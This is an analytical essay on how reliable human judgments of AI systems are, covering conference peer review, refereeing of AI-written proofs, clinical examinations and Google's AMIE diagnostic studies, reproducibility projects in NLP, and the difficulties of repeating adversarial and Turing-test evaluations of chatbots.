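The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured how much the conference's verdicts depend on which committee reviews a paper. In 2014, they sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021), and in 2021 they repeated the experiment with 10% of submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report that the 2021 committees reached different verdicts on 23% of the papers, and that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the process were rerun. The 2014 results were similar.

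The two figures are compatible because the committees reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of 1,000 papers and the committees disagree on 230.

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 135 | 115 |
| Committee A rejects | 115 | 635 |

Committee B rejects 46% of the papers that Committee A accepted, but accepts only 15% of those that A rejected (Cohen's kappa is 0.39). Rejections are therefore much more repeatable than acceptances. The agents' papers received very low scores, so a second panel would probably have rejected them too, though the experiments can't correct for the graders' personal stake.

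An accepted AI-written paper is weaker evidence of ability than it may seem, especially if its developer submitted several. If a developer submits five weak papers, each with a 15% chance of acceptance, there is a 56% chance that at least one is accepted. Kirgis and colleagues note that developers can report the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

### Errors, gaps and taste in proofs

Disagreements about proofs should be easier to resolve, since a referee who finds an error can often demonstrate it, whatever anyone thinks of the topic. In First Proof's second round, referees constructed a counterexample to a key claim in Moonshot's answer to problem 3. They also showed that two inequalities in Momus's answer to problem 4 were false, because enlarging both shapes in the problem by a factor c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

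The published summaries of the 39 verdicts include no case where referees disagreed about whether an answer should pass. That suggests much better agreement than at NeurIPS, but the referees met in one place and could ask each other mathematical questions, so they were not as independent as the two NeurIPS committees. A fair comparison would require sending the same answers to a second panel that had no contact with the first.

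Gaps in a proof are harder to judge than errors. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a claim that it wrongly described as established in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether the answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection. Problem 9 also called for taste, because it asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, which is a description of things that the numbers count. The three passing answers all gave correct interpretations, but the referees found each somewhat contrived or unnatural.

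A pass is also less certain than a demonstrated error, because it only means that the referees found nothing seriously wrong. Each of the 39 answers had two or three reports, so the thirty referees had about three answers each, and they met for two days. One referee who accepted Moonshot's answer to problem 6 warned that it was hard to check line by line. The organisers could measure how often referees miss errors by putting subtle ones into some correct proofs and counting how many the referees catch.

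### What a proof checker can settle

Software can do part of the referee's job. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, an author states definitions and theorems precisely enough for a program to check every step. The program accepts a quoted theorem only if someone has proved it in Lean or openly declared it as an assumption, so it would have exposed the theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented.

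In 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI published the model's solutions to ten open problems together with Lean proofs. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports that the company still hoped mathematicians would evaluate the results independently. Mathematicians have good reason to do so, because having Lean proofs doesn't mean that all ten prove what OpenAI asserts, as Zvi cautions in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

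A valid proof can prove the wrong theorem if a definition is faulty. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it with a definition that counts every odd number as prime. Any even number n is then the sum of n − 1 and 1, so the program correctly accepts a one-line proof of a statement that is not Goldbach's conjecture.

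*SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests models on software repairs with machine-checked proofs, screens out some tricks, such as a requirement so weak that it constrains nothing. But passing these screens doesn't establish that the formal specification matches the original problem. In *ProofLoom* (2026), two Lean experts wrote a seven-point rubric for judging how well a formal proof matches its source. A wrong conclusion limits the score to 3, and a proof that merely assumes its central step can score at most 5. Human judgement is still necessary and still has problems of reliability, but the referee can concentrate on the definitions and the statement while the proof-checking program verifies the argument.

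The program also can't check whether a correct theorem is worth having. For example, a coefficient of 12 in problem 9 counts the whole numbers from 1 to 12. One could define such a set for every coefficient and get Lean to accept a proof that the sizes match the coefficients, but no referee would regard that as an interpretation. A proof checker also can't establish whether the agent chose sensible data in papers whose conclusions rest on experiments, like those Kirgis and colleagues tested.

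## Clinical examinations and the AMIE studies

Much of a doctor's skill shows only in conversation with a patient, so medical examinations long relied on oral examiners who chose their own questions, as in Turing's viva voce. Until 2001, the clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians consisted of one long case, several short cases and an oral. Candidates could meet different patients and examiners, and researchers have since measured how much this kind of luck matters.

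### Hawks, doves and the luck of the case

Strict examiners are called hawks and lenient ones doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, cite a 1974 analysis in which 46.3% of one examiner's candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of other candidates.

A low pass rate could also mean that an examiner happened to see weak candidates. McManus and colleagues could rule this out in PACES, the examination that replaced the old one in 2001. Two examiners watch each consultation and mark it without conferring, so a consistent difference between their marks must come from the examiners themselves. If A marks with B, and B later marks with C, the researchers can also compare A with C. They analysed 142,030 marks given by 1,259 examiners to 10,145 candidates, using a model in which

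log-odds of a mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − height of the mark − examiner's severity

Severity had a standard deviation of 0.33 on this scale. By the formula, a candidate with an even chance of some mark from an average examiner would have a 42% chance if the examiner were one standard deviation stricter, and 34% if the examiner were two stricter. Most examiners were somewhere in the middle of the range, with hawks and doves at its ends.

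Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance that the model attributes to its three main sources, examiners for 12%, and differences in task difficulty for 1%. Adjusting the marks for examiner severity and task difficulty would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates, with 263 passing instead of failing and 156 failing instead of passing. The effect is small partly because ten examiners assess each candidate, which limits the influence of any one severe examiner, as *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* points out. Examiner severity can matter much more in other assessments. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of communication skills in which it accounted for 44% of the variability in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%.

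The 1% for tasks means that the seven tasks were about equally hard on average, but a candidate could still do much better on some than on others. A doctor who has just spent a year in cardiology may do well with a heart murmur and badly with a tremor. Researchers call this case specificity. The model leaves it out, and McManus and colleagues think it probably explains why the model fitted many middling candidates poorly. The mark on any one task correlated only 0.30 to 0.34 with the result of the whole examination, though disagreement between examiners also lowers that figure. Even after 14 marks, a candidate who got exactly the pass mark of 41 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 35 to 47.

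### Many short stations

Harden, Stevenson and colleagues (1975) introduced a remedy in *Assessment of clinical competence using objective structured examination*. Students rotate round stations in a hospital ward, where they might take a patient's history at one station and answer questions about their findings at the next. Examiners mark with checklists, using a scheme the organisers set in advance. The method became known as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). According to *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* (2013), it was designed to be more valid and reliable than the long and short cases. A modern OSCE often has eight to 12 timed stations, with trained actors as the patients.

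All the candidates face the same tasks, so nobody gets an easier patient by luck, and a candidate's weak subject affects only part of the result. But Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, says that examinations have to be long to reach high reliability, so a few stations aren't enough.

Checklists can also reward thoroughness over judgement. If a patient describes crushing chest pain, a student who works through 30 routine questions could score higher than an experienced doctor who asks five and calls an ambulance. The designer can give marks only for steps that matter in that case and deduct marks for delay, or can add an overall judgement. PACES examiners, for example, rate several aspects of a performance and then choose between clear pass, pass, fail and clear fail, each of which has a written description.

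An overall judgement leaves more room for examiners to be strict ("hawks") or lenient ("doves"), but it isn't necessarily a poor measure. Some PACES examiners felt less experienced at assessing the two communication stations and worried about marking them. McManus and colleagues found that those stations separated passing from failing candidates slightly better than the physical examination stations did.

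### Dividing up the variance

Generalisability theory estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and then predicts the reliability of other designs. Take an invented examination with these variances:

- candidate, 1.0: real differences in overall ability;
- examiner, 0.2: differences in severity;
- case, 1.0: differences in difficulty, and in how well each candidate copes with a particular case;
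- remainder, 0.8: everything else, such as an examiner's lapse of attention.

Call these variances P, E, C and R. If an examination uses e examiners and c cases and produces m marks per candidate, its reliability is

P / (P + E/e + C/c + R/m)

The numerator is the variance the examination is meant to measure. Averaging over more examiners, cases or marks reduces only the corresponding error.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
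|---|---|---|
| One examiner, one case | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8) | 0.33 |
| Five examiners, one case | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.04 + 1.0 + 0.16) | 0.45 |
| One examiner, five cases | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.16) | 0.64 |
| Ten cases, each with a different examiner | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.02 + 0.1 + 0.08) | 0.83 |

The second and third designs both produce five marks, but extra cases raise reliability much more than extra examiners do. Even an unlimited number of examiners watching one case could not raise it above 0.50, because the error from the choice of case would remain.

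If the candidate is an AI system, the tester is the examiner and each task is a case. One person who spends an afternoon testing a chatbot on one task is using the first design, however good their questions are. Asking four colleagues to judge the same conversation improves the result only slightly. Using other tasks helps more, provided they come from all the domains the verdict is supposed to cover.

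Reliability also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the systems are all close to the frontier and the candidate variance is only 0.1, the last design has a reliability of 0.33 instead of 0.83. Reaching 0.83 would take 100 cases, each with a different examiner. Someone testing a single system can't estimate the candidate variance, but can report the standard error of its score, which is the square root of the sum of the error terms in the formula. The standard error is 1.41 for one examiner and one case, and 0.45 for the last design.

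An AI system can also take the same case repeatedly without remembering it. Differences between its attempts are part of the remainder here, so a designer has to repeat some cases to measure them. The theory treats differences between examiners as error, but this assumption is disputed when raters judge harm.

If each mark costs the same, the formula favours one examiner per case. Ten cases with one examiner each give 0.83, while five cases with two each give 0.77. McManus and colleagues caution that an examiner may be less careful when nobody else is marking the same performance, and that they could not have measured severity with only one examiner per station. A designer could assign two examiners to each case in a sample and one to each of the rest.

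### AMIE and 20 physicians

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Google researchers Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used an examination of this kind to compare AMIE, a large language model trained for medical conversations, with 20 primary care physicians. Two OSCE laboratories, in Canada and India, supplied 20 experienced patient actors and most of the 159 scenarios.

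An actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human. Each conversation lasted at most 20 minutes. AMIE or the physician then listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and proposed tests and treatment.

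Three specialists, from a pool of 33, rated both consultations for each scenario without being told who had conducted them. They were given the correct diagnosis and notes on what a good consultation should cover. Many of the rating scales came from PACES. The researchers used the specialists' majority vote for diagnoses and the median for most other ratings.

AMIE's diagnoses were significantly more accurate, whether the researchers counted only the first diagnosis on the list or the first several. A diagnosis counted as correct if the specialists considered it at least closely related to the true one, but AMIE also led when only exact matches counted. The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 scales, all except those for referring the patient appropriately for further care and for giving answers free of invented information. The actors rated it significantly higher on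 25 of 26.

The physicians listed 5.36 diagnoses on average, whereas AMIE reliably listed ten. A longer list has more chances to include the right answer, which is the checklist problem again. The difference in length can't explain AMIE's lead on the first diagnosis, but it makes comparisons further down the list less informative.

Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those based on its own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE's advantage therefore seems to have come from interpreting the information rather than asking for it. A related Google model scored the diagnoses in this comparison, but its scores followed much the same pattern as the specialists' in the main study.

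### How far the specialists agreed

The 2024 preprint of *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* had only one specialist rate each scenario. In the published reviews of the 2025 version, a referee called the lack of information about rater numbers, training and reliability "a major weakness for all expert rater outcomes". The final version had three specialists rate each scenario and reported their agreement.

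The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025) reports rater agreement as Randolph's kappa, which assumes that each answer is equally likely by chance. The kappas ranged from 0.51, for asking about medication, to 0.91. But they are for the yes-or-no question of whether a specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the physician. Ties count as yes, so most answers were yes.

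Suppose each specialist answers yes in a random 95% of scenarios, without any tendency to pick the same ones. Two specialists will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Randolph's kappa is then

(0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

The supplement calls any kappa above 0.8 "almost perfect", yet Cohen's kappa would be 0 for these specialists. The researchers chose Randolph's version because "no" answers were rare on several scales. This is reasonable, since other coefficients can be very low even when raters seldom disagree. The high figures support the claim that specialists rarely considered AMIE worse, but they don't show that specialists agreed on how good a consultation was or on which few consultations AMIE handled badly. Publishing agreement on the original five-point ratings would help show whether they did.

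### Style, format and healthy patients

AMIE's replies were longer and more structured than the physicians', and the supplement acknowledges that this limited the blinding. A specialist who recognised the style could have favoured or penalised AMIE for being a machine. Peter Szolovits, another referee, suggested that the researchers could have asked the actors to guess which partner was human. Guesses from both the actors and the specialists would have shown how well the blinding worked.

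The format may also have put the physicians at a disadvantage. They had only two practice sessions with live text chat, which doctors seldom use for consultations, while AMIE had been trained for it. AMIE completed 159 scenarios, but the physicians averaged only about eight each. The study is therefore better evidence of how AMIE performs on such cases than of how it compares with physicians in general.

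The correct answer was no disease, or no new disease, in only 13 of the 159 scenarios. The referee who had criticised the ratings argued that well over 80% of a generalist's work with new symptoms consists of ruling disease out. A system that found a new disease in everyone would be wrong to do so in those 13 scenarios, but it would be wrong to do so in 80% of patients if that share had no new disease. Ten of the 13 scenarios were added to the study later. AMIE tended to do better on those ten too, but they were too few for a significant result.

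The actors may also have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients would, according to the supplement. In a simulation with AI-generated patients, AMIE's accuracy fell most when the patient spoke poor English. Nobody in the main study tried to make AMIE fail, and Tu and colleagues recommend extensive red teaming to complement it.

Google didn't choose the individual scenarios, which strengthened the design. It gave the two laboratories general guidance and let them pick the conditions, to reduce the risk of tuning AMIE to the test. The exception was a set of 14 UK scenarios from a public website, which could have been in the training data of AMIE's underlying model.

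### Later AMIE studies

Later studies have dealt with some of these limits. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) added skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents to the examination. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version that takes the history and drafts a note but is designed to avoid giving medical advice, leaving the decision to a supervising physician. The study compared this version with nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as physicians.

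Treatment often depends on what happens after the first visit. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in Nature in 2026, used scenarios with three visits, usually about two days apart, and new information at each. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that the study included 100 scenarios and 21 physicians. According to the preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), AMIE's treatment recommendations scored 94% for preciseness at the first visit, compared with 67% for the physicians', and the gap was about 20 points at the next two visits. A precise recommendation can still be wrong, so ratings of whether the treatment was appropriate are also needed to judge the recommendations.

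*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) replaced text chat with live video, which is closer to what physicians are used to. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77% (p = 0.039), though the gap narrowed when the top three diagnoses counted. The unfamiliar chat format therefore probably does not fully explain AMIE's earlier lead.

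The largest reported gap in that study was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% on the case-specific rubrics and the physicians scored 47%. The physicians may have missed important signs or skipped steps they thought unnecessary. Raters could tell these explanations apart by checking whether each omitted step would have changed the diagnosis or treatment.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE also talked to real patients before their urgent care appointments. In 60 surveys about these visits, physicians rated the preparation as somewhat unhelpful in four cases and somewhat harmful in one, but in 16 cases they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. In interviews, they compared its summaries to those of a third-year medical student. Because real patients, unlike actors, have no diagnosis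 set in advance, researchers who want to score AMIE's diagnoses have to wait for test results or follow the patients up.

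## Attempts to repeat published human evaluations

Each later AMIE study changed the system, the format or the comparison group, so none of them shows whether the original result would hold with new actors and specialists. Direct repeats of human evaluations are rare. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), Anya Belz, Craig Thomson and colleagues say that researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text and speech, virtually never question whether human evaluations are reproducible. Belz, Thomson, Ehud Reiter and partner labs set out to test this reproducibility in a project called ReproHum.

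Most of the repeated evaluations were much simpler than an adversarial test. People read and rated texts written by a computer and did not have to think of questions.

### 116 papers and six experiments

*Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (Reiter, 2023) describes how a team selected 116 papers from two leading NLP publications. None contained enough information for another lab to repeat the experiment under similar conditions, so the team wrote to the authors. It got no reply about 71 papers, and the replies about the other 45 provided the necessary details for only 15, or 13% of the 116.

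The team then chose six experiments, and all six had flaws in how the researchers had run, analysed or reported them. The flaws included bugs in code, randomisation errors and published results that didn't match the data. The project's paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), counts one experiment as sound, but a partner lab later found a flaw in it. The six experiments came from authors who were willing to answer questions, and Reiter thinks it plausible that such authors care more about their research than those who never replied.

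Peer review is unlikely to catch such mistakes. Reiter (2023, *Limits of pre-publication reviewing*) points out that a reviewer may notice a badly designed experiment but can't see that a bug caused evaluators to rate the wrong texts. Authors don't often correct such mistakes afterwards either. One of the two publications told Reiter that between 2013 and 2022 it had issued only one correction to experimental results.

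An exact copy of a flawed experiment would repeat its flaws, so the project decided to standardise each experiment before having two labs repeat it. Exact copying was also hard. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports that one lab ran into difficulties despite having a precise description of the original experiment, and finished only because the original authors helped. For later repeats, the project stopped trying to match every detail, reasoning that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. When something was unclear, the organisers agreed on a solution that both labs used.

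### Measuring how close two results are

The project's main measure for single scores is CV*, a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. *RecourseBench* (2026) gives the formula, which as a percentage is

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

Here n is the number of results, m is their mean, and s* is their standard deviation, adjusted because small samples tend to underestimate it. For two results, CV* is 99.7 times their difference divided by their mean, which is almost exactly the difference as a percentage of the mean.

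In one experiment, evaluators rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The main system scored 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. The published value of CV* follows if 1 is first subtracted from each score, so that the scale starts at zero:

99.7 × (3.71 − 2.85)/3.28 = 26.1

In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) call values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor, based on the repeats so far. The standard for a good value varies between fields. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) gives typical values below 10% for enzyme assays and above 300% for measurements of virus concentration. It also warns that estimates of the underlying variation are less reliable when they are based on only two results.

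A study's conclusion can hold even when its CV* is medium or poor. All three sets of questions and answers in the readability experiment scored lower in the repeat, but their order stayed the same. The new evaluators were evidently stricter. The lower scores wouldn't matter to someone choosing the best system, but with a pass mark of 4, the main system would have passed the first time and failed the second. The project therefore also reports correlations between the scores, and the share of pairs of systems that stay in the same order.

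### Results of the repeats

Labs reported their repeats in a yearly exercise called ReproNLP. Its 2025 round added eight repeats of six experiments, and Belz and colleagues describe that round as probably the last.

| What evaluators judged | Evaluators per study | Repeats | Mean CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least informative of four summaries | 7 | 1 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
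| Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning | 120 in each repeat | 2 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 1 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 1 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Better of two summaries | 4 | 2 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a definition contained an error | 2 | 1 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

In the last experiment, two people checked definitions that three systems had written for scientific terms. The original pair agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' respective definitions contained an error. For the new pair, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so nearly all the difference between the systems disappeared.

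Belz and colleagues had language models do the same task to see which pair was closer to the truth. The models' figures were 25%, 35% and 85%, much closer to the original figures. This makes the new pair look unusual, but it isn't independent proof, because language models may share habits of judgement that people don't have.

Across the 2023 to 2025 rounds, labs repeated evaluations of 26 qualities such as fluency or informativeness. CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. The original authors in the later batch had all agreed to take part and supplied detailed information, so a random selection of published evaluations would probably be harder to reproduce.

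Repeated evaluations tended to give closer results when they used more evaluators. Belz and colleagues count 14 evaluations with seven or more evaluators, and CV* was below 23 in all but one. Results were also more consistent when evaluators chose from only a few possible answers, while the two least consistent results came from asking people to count items in a text. Direct comparisons between systems averaged a CV* of 16.35, against 23.06 for rating each system separately. These are only associations, and many of the direct comparisons also had large groups of evaluators.

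A three-party Turing test has all of these favourable features, since many interrogators each compare two witnesses and give one of two verdicts. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes its games with Prolific workers as a replication of those with students. By the formula above, CV* for the models with the persona is about 9 for GPT-4.5 and about 35 for LLaMa. LLaMa with the persona won more than half its games in only one of the groups. The two groups were deliberately different, so this is a harder test than ReproHum's, but it shows that these features don't guarantee a repeatable verdict.

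### Why a conversation can't be replayed

In a rating task, new evaluators can judge exactly the same texts as the original evaluators, but in an adversarial conversation the tester chooses each question after reading the last answer. For example, the tester who asked for gluten-free dinners objected to the soy sauce in Wednesday's stir-fry. If a new chatbot suggests risotto for Wednesday, her objection no longer applies, and the old transcript has no question about whether the stock cube contains wheat.

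Software could keep the old chatbot's answers and ask the new one only for the final reply. But this would test how well the new chatbot repairs a plan it didn't write, not whether it would have made the mistake.

Conversations quickly diverge from the old transcript, even with an unchanged chatbot if its answers vary. If, after each reply, the tester has an 80% chance of still asking the next question in the transcript, the chance that all the questions still fit is 41% (0.8⁴) after four replies and 11% after ten.

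Replaying only the testers' opening questions is the easiest substitute for repeating a human evaluation. It preserves the tasks and the testers' first ideas, and anyone can run it on every new model. But it loses all the criticism and follow-up, leaving a fixed, human-written benchmark.

Scripted branches preserve some of the follow-up. The designer writes one next message for an answer containing gluten, another for an answer over budget, and so on. With three kinds of answer at each step, a conversation with five questions needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 scripted messages, unless some branches merge. Somebody also has to classify each reply, and two people may classify it differently. A script works well for comparing versions of a model on known weaknesses, but it can't reveal a weakness that its author didn't foresee.

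Of these substitutes, only recruiting new testers from the same population preserves the search. The new testers get the same instructions and time as the original ones but ask their own questions. Because each conversation will be different, the comparison has to be between rates over many testers. The same population also becomes harder to find as time passes. Jones and Bergen note that a machine's success depends on people's changing ideas of humans and machines, and students recruited in 2027 will have had two more years of practice with chatbots than those recruited in 2025.

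Copying the old materials exactly can make a repeat less faithful. Jones and Bergen's instructions to the models included news from November 2024 to March 2025, to supply the models with recent events. A model given the same list in 2027 would refer to two-year-old news, while the human witness would talk about that week's news. A more faithful repeat would copy the rule for choosing the news and update the list.

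### Models that are no longer available

New testers can't question a model that its developer has withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 14 April 2025 that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which programs use its models. The announcement came the month after Jones and Bergen's preprint, and the removal came ten months before their paper appeared in PNAS. The model's last day in GitHub's coding assistant was set for 7 July, according to the company's *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025).

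Outsiders therefore had about three months to repeat the study's main result through the ordinary API. They can still reanalyse the published transcripts or give them to new judges, but they can't ask GPT-4.5 new questions. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as a replacement. If GPT-4.1 won only half its games, nobody could tell whether the model was less humanlike or the interrogators were better.

The study's other machines can help with this problem. ELIZA follows published rules, and anyone with enough computing power can run LLaMa because Meta released it for download, although Jones and Bergen used a hosting company's "Turbo" version, which may not behave identically. If new interrogators chose these two about as often as before, a different result for the replacement would probably be due to the change of model. A designer can plan for this by including at least one system that nobody can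 withdraw.

The remaining OpenAI models won't be available for much longer. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5, which Jones and Bergen used in their 15-minute games, on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 and the version of GPT-4o in the study on 14 January 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for most models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models such as GPT-4.5. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but researchers who can't should carry out any repeat before they publish.

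### Silent changes and chance

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's list of withdrawn models includes gpt-4-turbo-preview, a general name that pointed to a dated version. If a company redirects such a name, a researcher's unchanged code will run on a different model. Jones and Bergen avoided this by using dated versions of both OpenAI models. Even with a dated version, outsiders can't see whether the company has changed the software around the model, such as a safety filter.

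Researchers can check whether a system changed during a study by sending it the same questions at the start and end. They need to ask each question several times, because the answers vary even when the system stays the same. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) asked each question 11 times to measure this variation, at a temperature of 1, the value Jones and Bergen also used. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The answers suggest a change only if they differ more between the two dates than within each date. Lowering the temperature would reduce the variation, but the system tested would then differ from the one people use at the normal setting.

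Chance alone can make two results look far apart. If a model's true win rate is 70% and two teams each run 100 independent games, their results will differ by up to about 13 percentage points in 95% of cases. A 13-point difference gives a CV* of about 18, which indicates only medium reproducibility, even though the true win rate is the same for both teams.

CV* is even less suitable for rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations, and one team finds three failures in 100 conversations while another finds seven. Chance produces a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Yet CV* is 80 if the teams report failure rates, and only 4 if they report success rates of 97% and 93%. A confidence interval for the difference between the two rates avoids this problem, because it has the same width whether the teams report failures or successes.

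### What a report has to record

ReproHum's labs filled in a standard datasheet for each experiment, covering details such as the number of evaluators and the possible answers. For an adversarial test, another team would need:

- how the researchers recruited, paid and trained the testers, and the exact instructions the testers received;
- the dated version of the model, the company that hosted it, the dates of use, the temperature, any hidden instructions, and tools such as web search;
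- every attempt, including practice runs, crashes and conversations that testers abandoned, with the reason for each exclusion;
- complete transcripts, with a code for each tester so that readers can see which conversations came from the same person;
- the rule for the verdict, who applied it, and each rater's verdict before any discussion;
- the stopping rule, and whether the researchers fixed it before testing began.

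Exclusion rules are easy to overlook, but a team that used a different rule could get a different win rate from the same games. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after exclusions, whereas 284 participants who each completed four games as interrogator would have produced 1,136.

Conferences mostly let authors decide whether to provide such records. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins quotes the policy of CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. The policy "strongly" encourages authors to provide supplementary materials, under a heading that marks this step as optional.

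Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything, because patients' conversations contain medical details and testers may mention their own families or employers. Jones and Bergen published anonymised transcripts, which works for small talk. In a medical conversation, however, the detail that identifies a patient may also be the one the chatbot misunderstood, and nobody can check the verdict without it. metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* argues that an independent scientist should still be able to verify the claims, if necessary by travelling to the authors' institution to use an offline computer.

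Red-team transcripts can contain working instructions for causing harm, so anonymising them doesn't make them safe to publish. Researchers can publish the rules, the number of attempts and the verdicts, and show the full conversations only to a vetted team under a confidentiality agreement. That team could check the count of successes and recruit its own testers, but everyone else would have to trust its report.
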